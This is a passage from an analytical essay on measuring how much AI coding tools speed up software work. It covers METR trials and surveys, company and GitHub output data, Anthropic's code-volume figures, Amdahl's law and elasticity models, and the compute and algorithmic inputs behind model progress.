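The bias is worse for anyone trying to measure growth, because AI can improve a great deal without changing the result. If a better AI cuts seven of the ten tasks to 15 minutes, the true saving rises to about 53%, but a trial whose participants withhold all seven will again show no saving. METR thinks withholding affected only a minority of developers and tasks in this trial, which limits the bias, but expects the problem to grow as AI improves.

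METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and couldn't say how long either had taken. However, some developers chose tasks that suited their agents, and the time saved on those may overstate the value gained. On balance, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound.

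The table is weak evidence for a growth rate. For the returning developers, the speed factor rose from 0.84 to 1.22, an increase of 45%. If the trials were about eight months apart, that is about 75% a year, compared with 41% for Moore's law. But even if the only errors were random and independent, the interval for the increase would run from about 5% to 100%, which is anywhere from 8% a year to nearly tripling each year. The calculation also compares 16 developers with ten of the same people when they were paid a third as much and chose their tasks differently. The new recruits had tools from the same months and saved only 4% of their time. That difference may be due to chance, but the estimate of a real trend should not depend on which group of developers the analyst picks.

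The trials suggest that developers' speed rises much more slowly than the time horizon. Between February and November 2025, the best model's horizon grew from one hour to 5.3 hours, or 2.4 doublings. The returning developers' measured speed rose by about half a doubling over a similar period. Selection probably explains part of the difference, but it could explain all of it only if the true gain in speed were very large.

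### Ways to measure uplift without a ban on AI

METR decided to change the design because more data of the same kind would have had the same bias. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to agree to work without AI. Another possibility is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and the result would be less precise.

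Researchers can also study ordinary work without running an experiment. Epoch AI had AI models judge how long an engineer without AI would have needed to produce what contributors produced in a day. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built something else. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which analyzes Claude Code transcripts from METR staff, has the same limitation. The estimated savings may also have been higher for people who ran more agents at once, which makes it harder to separate the effect of better models from that of changed working habits.

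According to *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the 2025 trial, the original measurement is unlikely ever to be repeated because AI is now so widespread in software work. The paper also describes a growing feeling that the models of 2026 speed developers up by at least 50%. That may be right, but the developers of early 2025 also felt faster when they were actually slower.

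### What 349 technical workers reported

METR's survey of early 2026 is the most careful attempt so far to turn such impressions into useful numbers. METR asked about the value of people's work as well as their speed. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI. The median answers put the increase in value at 1.4 to 2 times, compared with a median estimate of 3 times for speed.

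METR had expected speed to exceed value by more than it did, because people take on extra work once AI makes it quick. Its example is an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Counting the hours replaced gives an uplift of 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website matters little. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have this kind of speed in mind when they answer the company's own surveys, which would inflate their answers.

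Two findings give reason to doubt the size of the reported gains. Someone who thinks last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that without AI they would have delivered half the value in one month, but answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR's staff also reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the usual exaggeration, but they may also have overcorrected or do work that AI helps with less.

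METR also checked the answers of the seven people who put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. It found public work from only two of them, and is confident that both overstated the change. The sample probably doesn't represent programmers in general, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and 37% of respondents were academics or PhD students.

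The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large benefit because employers receive most of the value of faster work, a language model estimated the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay.

If the respondents overestimate by a factor of about 1.5, as the developers in 2025 did, then a reported doubling of value is really a gain of about a third, and a reported threefold gain in speed is really twofold. This is only an illustration, since the factor comes from 16 people judging their speed with early tools, and there is no good reason to expect it to hold for a different question a year later.

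If respondents exaggerated both figures by the same factor, the 54% rise in reported value between March 2025 and March 2026 would be unaffected. But they gave the 2025 figure, 1.3, from memory, and METR notes that it matches the roughly 32% gain that developers perceived in the 2025 trial. Those developers were actually slower with AI. So respondents may remember fairly well what people mistakenly believed in 2025.

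The true growth since then could therefore be faster than 54% if the real starting point was below 1, or slower if people exaggerate more now that they can watch agents produce large amounts of code. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their answers for 2027 match the 2.5 they forecast. That would be a good test of their consistency, but consistent beliefs can still be wrong, so the survey needs to be paired with an experiment.

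### Comparing one model with the next

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which every participant used AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later model from the same company. Each had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

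This design removes the two worst problems of the earlier follow-up. Nobody has to work without AI, and participants can't withhold tasks because METR chooses them. However, the experiment measures only the ratio between two levels of uplift. If people with Opus 4.6 worked twice as fast as people without AI, then people with Fable 5 worked 3.6 times as fast as those without it, but the pilot can't show whether Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed.

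The ratio is more useful for measuring growth. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so the two models are less than ten months apart. A 1.8-fold gain in ten months is about twofold in a year, and a shorter gap would make the annual factor higher. This is the most direct experimental sign so far that uplift can grow quickly. The survey's respondents expected much slower growth for their work as a whole, since their forecast for March 2027 was only 25% above their estimate for March 2026.

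The survey and the pilot don't necessarily conflict, because the respondents were judging their whole job, while the pilot used a single task whose result a computer can measure exactly.

The size of the speed-up also depends on whether METR measured the time to reach a given result or the improvement made in a given time. Making a script faster usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If improvement grows with the square root of the hours spent, a model that reaches a given result 1.8 times as fast produces only about 35% more improvement in the same time, compared with 80% if improvement grows in proportion to the hours. A team that needs a fixed result soon would therefore gain more from Fable 5 than a team that has eight hours and wants the best possible script.

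### An experiment that could measure growth

Each of these studies gives only a level or a single ratio, and their methods differ, so arranging the results by date doesn't produce a trend. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a design that would. Every few months, researchers would collect about 50 new tasks that are economically important, fairly hard and easy to grade. Engineers would do them with either the current model or the next one, and researchers would rotate the engineers so that nobody sees the same task twice. Multiplying the ratios from successive comparisons would give the growth in uplift over several years. For example, if one model makes people 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did, and the next adds another factor of 1.4, people would be 2.1 times as fast as they were with the first of the three models.

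The essay estimates that testing a model on 50 one-hour tasks would cost around $10,000. Each comparison needs two models, so four comparisons six months apart would cover two years and cost about $80,000. If the times vary as much as they did in METR's 2025 trial, each ratio would have an error of about a factor of 1.3 in either direction, and the combined ratio across all four comparisons would have an error of about a factor of 1.6.

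That would be accurate enough to distinguish yearly doubling from the pace of Moore's law. If uplift doubles every year, the chain would show roughly fourfold growth after two years, with an interval of about 2.5 to 6.5 times, or 1.6 to 2.5 times a year. The lower end is still above the 1.41 times a year of Moore's law. The experiment would probably not show whether growth sped up or slowed down within the two years. Detecting that would take more tasks or a longer chain.

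Errors that affect every comparison in the same direction are more serious, because they compound when the ratios are multiplied. If each of four ratios were 10% too high, their product would overstate the growth by 46%. According to the essay, one likely cause of such an error is the choice of tasks. AI companies train new models on tasks that are valuable and easy to check, and researchers would choose tasks for the experiment by the same criteria. The experiment would then find a larger speed-up than engineers get in their normal work.

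Tasks also go out of date. According to the essay, engineers spent a lot of time building basic web-page components by hand before Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely automated that work. Researchers could therefore use two sets of tasks in each comparison, one from the work people did before the new model arrived and one from the work they do with it. The gain in value should lie between the two results, according to the argument in METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026).

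A baseline without AI would still help convert the ratios into an absolute level. The essay suggests expressing everything in hours of work by an unassisted engineer from 2022, and using old tasks for which researchers already have human times. METR's time-horizon tasks are the obvious candidates, but AI can now do many of them alone, so they are of little use for measuring what a person adds.

The same problem will eventually affect the new tasks, so the essay also recommends testing the AI alone and comparing its results with those of the person and AI together. Hours of human work are a sensible measure as long as the person improves the result. Once the AI does equally well alone, the human time needed falls to almost nothing and the calculated speed-up becomes infinite, even if the AI takes all day to finish.

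## Software output, and why faster coding does not multiply through

Experiments measure how quickly programmers finish a task, but most people care about the software that results. Companies and code-hosting sites keep records of this output, often from before anyone used AI, and the records cover far more work than any trial. Their main weakness is that nobody assigned AI use at random, so an analyst has to estimate what the same people would have produced without it.

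The records also count different things. Programmers save their work in commits, which are small bundles of related changes. One or more commits make up a pull request, and after merging enough pull requests, a project's developers publish a release, a numbered version that people can install. AI's measured effect mostly shrinks from commits to pull requests to releases, as the counts get closer to software that people use.

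### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to merge twice as many pull requests a month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months.

The company approached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise.

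It is less certain how much of this increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person began using AI, and adjusted for changes over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these two methods understate the effect because both attribute the company-wide surge of early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI.

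The company was also unusually well suited to AI. It set no limit on AI spending, and much of its code was new. When developers adopted AI, their output rose 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

The raw increase is about 1.9 times a year, close to doubling. But over that year the share of pull requests labelled as written by AI went from near zero to about 90%, a change that can happen only once. To double again, the company would need much better AI, or much better ways of using it.

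The gain kept growing after people adopted AI, from 1.5 times after three months to 2 times after nine. Growth from practice should level off once developers have learned the tools, but growth from better models could continue for as long as the models improve. He and colleagues could not separate the two, because everyone's use of AI rose steeply in the same months that the new models arrived. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

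Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, though $856 a month is still small compared with a developer's salary.

Human review did not keep up, as pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The steady revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it would not reflect faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

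### From commits to downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer active on the same date one year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been less reliable because many apparent non-users may have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

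The table shows the effects of three generations of tools 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit and run code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request.

| Quantity counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
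| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | about +30% |

The widely quoted 180% increase in commits is the sum of three estimates from different years and partly different people, so no single group of developers is known to have had an increase that large. The release figures are the least certain. Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

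People may take up a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, and Docker may have caused some of that rise. So busy periods can't explain most of the 109% gain from interactive agents.

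He and colleagues could not tell whether better models or practice drives the growth in coding activity, but this study suggests that better models contribute more. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits fell, then held steady until November 2025, when it rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete had no such rise, and the model underlying autocomplete did not change in that period.

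The effect on what people use is much weaker. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google's store, new apps had been declining for years but recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. Yet the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months did not rise in either store. On Apple's, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

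Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have not benefited users much, even by better suiting individual needs. The claim about individual needs seems too strong. If 14% of the 100,000 apps from April 2026 reach ten ratings, that is 14,000 apps, compared with at most 10,500 a month in early 2025. More apps may be finding a small audience, even though total use is flat. People have only so much time for apps, and new ones take time to be discovered.

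App store counts also miss software that organisations build for themselves, such as a useful internal tool with 20 users. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't measure how much money was involved or whether the tools worked, and purchased software's share of US investment was still rising.

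### Anthropic's 8-fold and 45-fold figures

The largest reported increases are in lines of code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 but rose during 2025, so if the baseline includes 2025, the increase from 2024 would be more than eightfold. The figure is an average over all contributors, so the median engineer may have gained less.

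Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports an even larger increase from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, with daily code per engineer in the third quarter more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a code contribution or state how much of the AI's code reaches users without human editing.

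These figures probably do not form one series. Kwa gives the ratio as 2.5 for the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 for the first quarter of 2026, a 2.3-fold increase, and the rise to 8 in the following quarter was 1.4-fold. Going from 8 to 45 in one more quarter would be a 5.6-fold increase, or a doubling about every five weeks.

New models may have caused some of that jump, but the definition may also have changed. The figure of 8 covers code that engineers merged, while the filing's figure covers code they "contributed". Anthropic has used different definitions before. In May it attributed more than 80% of merged code to Claude, and noted that its leaders' estimate of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code. A growth rate calculated from 8 and 45 would be unreliable unless Anthropic published both quarters on the same basis.

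Lines of code are a poor measure of output. A programmer who replaces 500 lines with 50 that do the same job has usually improved the program, but by this measure has produced very little. AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI made developers slower, yet Kwa reports that the ten developers who finished tasks both with and without AI added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it.

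Lines of code also don't measure whether the code is correct, maintainable, or wanted. Anthropic calls its figure of 8 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. When asked in March how much AI had multiplied their output, its research staff gave a median estimate of 4, which Anthropic thinks was probably also too high.

Commit counts have a similar problem. According to Anthropic, GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. No measure of finished software has grown anywhere near 14-fold.

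### Amdahl's law

A simple rule explains much of the gap between coding and finished software. Amdahl's law originally described how much faster a computer program runs when only part of it speeds up. If *b* is the share of working time that coding took before AI, and *g* is how many times faster coding has become, then

uplift = 1 / (*b*/*g* + 1 − *b*)

The first term in the denominator, *b*/*g*, is the time coding now takes, and 1 − *b* is the time for everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and talking to users. For example, METR's engineer spent half the day on pull requests, so uplift on old tasks levelled off at twofold. The table shows how the yearly gains shrink if coding speed doubles every year.

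| Year | Coding speed-up | Uplift | Gain over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.88 | 6% |

The AI improves by the same factor every year, but the person gains less each year. By the fourth year, coding takes 6% of the remaining working time, so another doubling can save only 3% of it. A forecaster who compounded the first year's 33% gain would expect an uplift of 3.2 after four years, instead of 1.88.

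The ceiling is 1/(1 − *b*), so it depends heavily on how much of the job is coding. It is 5 if coding took 80% of the time and 10 if it took 90%. Few professional programmers spend 90% of their time writing code, though someone working alone on a hobby project might. This is one reason individuals can get large speed-ups that are not typical of a company.

### What changes when more code can replace other work

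Amdahl's law assumes that a job needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In practice, people can sometimes use cheap code to save on other work. A team that once spent a week arguing about two designs can now build both and compare them. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily this works. Kwa uses a standard economic formula that includes it:

uplift = [*b* × *g*^(σ−1) + 1 − *b*]^(1/(σ−1))

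Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches *g*^*b*, which for *b* = 0.5 is the square-root rule that METR used in its example of documents and pull requests. The formula assumes that people divide their time optimally under the new conditions. The next table applies the formula to the same four years, again with *b* at 0.5.

| Coding speed-up | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
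| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 2.18 | 2.83 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 2.56 | 4 | 8.5 |

After the first doubling, the four columns are too close for any existing experiment to distinguish. After the fourth, they differ by a factor of more than four. If σ is below 1, uplift has a ceiling, which is 4 when σ is 0.5. If σ is exactly 1, uplift grows 41% a year as long as coding speed doubles yearly, the same pace as Moore's law. If σ is above 1, the yearly gains grow toward a full doubling, because people move nearly all their time into coding.

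So whether faster coding compounds depends mostly on σ, and estimates of σ vary widely. Demirer and colleagues put it at 0.25. They treat software production as a chain of six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as checking the code and fitting it together. They chose the values that best reproduced autocomplete's effects, which shrink from 228% for lines to 10% for releases.

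With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, so autocomplete had already reached the limit of what faster coding alone could achieve. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than twice that limit, so if the model is right, they must also be helping with later stages. The estimate is rough, though, because it uses one tool from 2022 and assumes the same elasticity at every stage.

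### Kwa's estimate from eight times the code

In July 2026 Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold figure to estimate how much faster its researchers were working overall. He assumed they had spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helped with nothing else, and that the new code was as concise and useful as the old. If σ is 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

His main finding is that other values of σ give nearly the same answer. The amount of code a person produces depends on their coding speed and the time they spend coding, and that time changes with σ.

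| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | impossible | none | none |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding as coding gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase. The difference in the size of the speed-up and the difference in time spent coding nearly cancel.

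They cancel this neatly only because 8 is close to *e*², or 7.39, where the effect of small changes in σ disappears. Putting the later figure of 45 into the same formulas gives an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1, and 12 if it is 2. We can therefore infer much less about uplift from 45 than from 8, even if Anthropic measured both in the same way.

The assumption about coding time also matters more than σ does. Kwa fixed *b* at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, but said he was very unsure of it. With σ at 1, lowering *b* to 0.3 would reduce the uplift to 1.9, and raising it to 0.7 would increase the uplift to 4.3.

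Kwa thinks σ is probably at least 0.5, because lower values require implausibly fast coding and very little time spent on it. At 0.25, the value from Demirer and colleagues, coding would have to be about 270 times faster and take up only 1.5% of researchers' time. The two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, since Demirer's concerns stages of public software projects and Kwa's concerns the working time of researchers at one company. But the mismatch could also mean that much of Anthropic's extra code is worth less than the old code, in which case 8 is the wrong starting number.

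In a second version, Kwa allowed for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than important code. If low-stakes code took half of coding time, for example, eight times the code would mean a 23-fold speed-up on that half and a 2.8-fold speed-up on the rest, for an overall uplift of 2.5. Across the mixtures he considers plausible, the overall uplift ranges from 2.3 to 2.7.

He lists three reasons why the truth could be lower:

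- **Longer code.** If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the middle of the range from METR's 2025 trial, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.
- **Barely useful code.** Researchers may produce many things that they would never have written by hand and that contribute little.
- **Poor use of time.** The formula assumes that people do whatever advances the research most, but programming with AI can also be fun.

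Kwa doubts that longer code explains much. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the ratio was 2.5, so the later rise to 8 can't come mainly from the switch from human code to longer AI code. He also thinks it unlikely that AI speeds up only a small amount of unimportant code, or that Anthropic's count of contributors, which includes anyone who added code in the past twelve months, has changed enough to distort the average.

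Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. He estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value. By the square-root rule, that is an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5. There is no good way to choose between the two uplift estimates without examining the code, but both are far below 8.

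Quarterly changes in uplift may be more reliable than its level, because a constant exaggeration would cancel out. Under the square-root rule, uplift rose 52% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, and 17% in the next quarter. Either rate would be very fast growth if it continued for a year, but two changes are too few to establish a trend. A growing share of barely useful code would also inflate both figures.

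### Work that was not worth doing before

Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick, are an example of what METR calls task substitution. Suppose a chart would take ten hours to program by hand and is worth as much as one hour of ordinary work. If AI doubles the programmer's speed, the chart takes five hours and still isn't worth making. At 16 times the speed, it takes about 38 minutes, so the programmer makes it. The chart then adds ten hours to a count of the work AI has replaced, but only one hour's worth of value.

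Every improvement in AI makes more such jobs worthwhile. The hours replaced can therefore keep growing quickly after the gain in value has slowed, and a trend based on those hours will overstate the gain. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how the tasks in a project depend on each other and redoing all of a project's statistics to check a single result.

In a much larger example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had not assigned anyone to spend four years on it, which suggests that the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's other work. They were presumably worth more than the time the engineer spent supervising. Their value is between the two, and it could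 easily be large.

Kwa uses the same reasoning to set a minimum value for the extra code. He reports that people at METR mostly get less than a 25-fold speed-up on their barely useful projects. If they choose their projects sensibly, an hour spent on one should be worth at least an hour of their main work. That hour usually replaces fewer than 25 hours of hand programming, so each hour replaced is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of main work. This minimum is very low, but it means the extra code still has some value.

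Task substitution may also explain some of the app-store results. An app that a developer releases only because it now takes a weekend to build, instead of three months, is often one that few people wanted.

### When AI also reviews, tests and specifies

The best reply to Amdahl's law is that the rest of the job need not stay at its old speed. AI already reviews code and writes tests, and it may come to do more of the work of deciding what a program should do. If other work becomes *h* times faster, the rule becomes

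uplift = 1 / (*b*/*g* + (1 − *b*)/*h*)

Suppose again that coding starts out as half of the working time and its speed doubles every year, but other work also gets 20% faster each year. After four years the uplift is 3.7 instead of 1.88. The yearly gains are 50%, 41%, 34% and 29%, and they keep falling towards 20% because the part of the job that improves most slowly sets the long-run growth rate.

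Demirer and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is already moving, since each generation of tools helps with later stages of development than the one before. Their results partly support this. Measured in doublings, about a third of autocomplete's gain in commits carried through to pull requests, compared with two-thirds for interactive agents. But the share that carried through to releases was about a third for autocomplete and a quarter for interactive agents. The release estimates are imprecise, so the true share may not have fallen, but there is no sign yet that it has risen. The obstacle may have moved from preparing changes to releasing them.

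AI's wider role is easiest to see in code review, where Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. In a test on past code, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. But Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck, so the automated reviewer has not yet replaced human reviewers there.

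In open-source AI projects, some people seem to deal with the bottleneck by reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the projects of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, a share that has not changed since early 2024. For pull requests from contributors who run fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%. These contributors already had less of their work reviewed before agents arrived, so AI is not the only reason for the gap, but the gap has widened.

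Skipping a review saves time immediately, but a missed fault may not cause problems for months. A fall in the human review rate could therefore mean either that AI is reviewing the code well or that nobody is reviewing it properly. A company like the one He and colleagues studied could find out by randomly assigning pull requests to AI review alone or to both AI and human review. It would need to track faults, security problems and the effort of later changes for at least a year.

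If the bottleneck were lifting, the number of releases would also start to grow nearly as fast as the number of commits, with no increase in faults per release, and gains in older code would begin to match those in new code. Time records would show people spending fewer hours on specification, testing and review for each feature that reaches users, without spending the saved hours on repairs later. Total use of public apps would have to rise too, which depends on whether people want more software as well as on how quickly AI can produce it.

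## What has driven the gains, and which inputs could run short

AI's effect on software output will keep growing only if the models keep improving, especially at the tasks that surround coding. Four inputs have driven the improvement. Companies have used more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They have found better methods and data, so the same compute produces a more capable model. They have added reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. They have also let models do more computation on each attempt, by reasoning at length or working for hours as agents.

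These inputs overlap, since reinforcement learning is a better method that also uses training compute. Any percentage split between them is therefore rough.

### Compute and algorithms

Algorithmic progress lets companies reach the same capability with less training compute each year. If methods become three times as efficient, a company can match last year's model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would have needed three times as much with the old methods. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

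*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that software efficiency rises about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *capabilities index*, researchers make such estimates by putting many models on one scale of capability and using data on each model's compute to calculate how much of the improvement came from extra compute. They credit the rest to software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses time horizons to estimate a rate of 3.5 times a year, with an interval of 1.9 to 37. An Epoch AI newsletter essay gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

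The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely publish their training compute. One common method also assumes that every company has equally good software at any given date. According to the Epoch AI essay, this assumption could cause so much error that the true growth rate is nine times slower than the estimate. Most estimates also miss improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

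Much of the progress may come from data rather than algorithms. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would add up to a millionfold gain, but the two models don't look that different. Epoch AI thinks better data explains a large part of the gain. For example, developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

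Some methods also save more compute the more a company uses. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needs 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending that trend to 10^23 operations gives a saving of more than 20,000 times, but nobody tested the several orders of magnitude in between. If the trend holds, some of the measured progress comes from using old ideas at a larger scale, and that progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

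Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes an estimate from Whitfill and colleagues that 46% of the growth in time horizon came from algorithms, and uses a range of 31% to 71%. By Whitfill and colleagues' figures, doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. With a 46% share for algorithms, that means roughly 2.3 times as much actual compute and a twofold gain in efficiency.

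Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says outsiders usually overestimate the training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

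But a company also needs compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of the compute a company spends on research and development. So Kaplan's figure shows that Anthropic's training runs were fairly small, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have found its better methods with few chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

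### Limits on chips, power and money

The world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). That is a doubling about every five months. Supply could grow this fast partly because the chip industry already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and its factories could switch to AI chips. Each factory can make that switch only once, after which producing more chips requires more factories.

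Money also limits growth in compute. O'Neill and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, roughly the pace of Moore's law, spending has to grow 3.2-fold a year to keep up. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026), though this covers the whole company. A budget of $140 billion that grew 3.2-fold a year would reach about $450 billion after one year, $1.4 trillion after two and $4.6 trillion after three. No company could spend $4.6 trillion in a year, so growth in compute has to slow within a few years unless chips become cheaper much faster.

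The same arithmetic applies to electricity. If computing per watt also improves by 40% a year, a data centre that uses one gigawatt today would need about 33 gigawatts in three years to stay on the trend. That is roughly the average electricity use of the United Kingdom.

These limits would slow the growth of compute without stopping it, and better algorithms could make up for some of the loss. In its original time-horizon paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the time horizon's growth "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms to compensate in part. METR later investigated Anthropic and found no clear bottleneck, Zvi reports, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. Better algorithms can compensate only if algorithmic progress can continue without ever-growing compute, and Whitfill and colleagues assume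 that it can't.

### What slower compute growth would do to the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom, Joel Becker, works at METR, begin with two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

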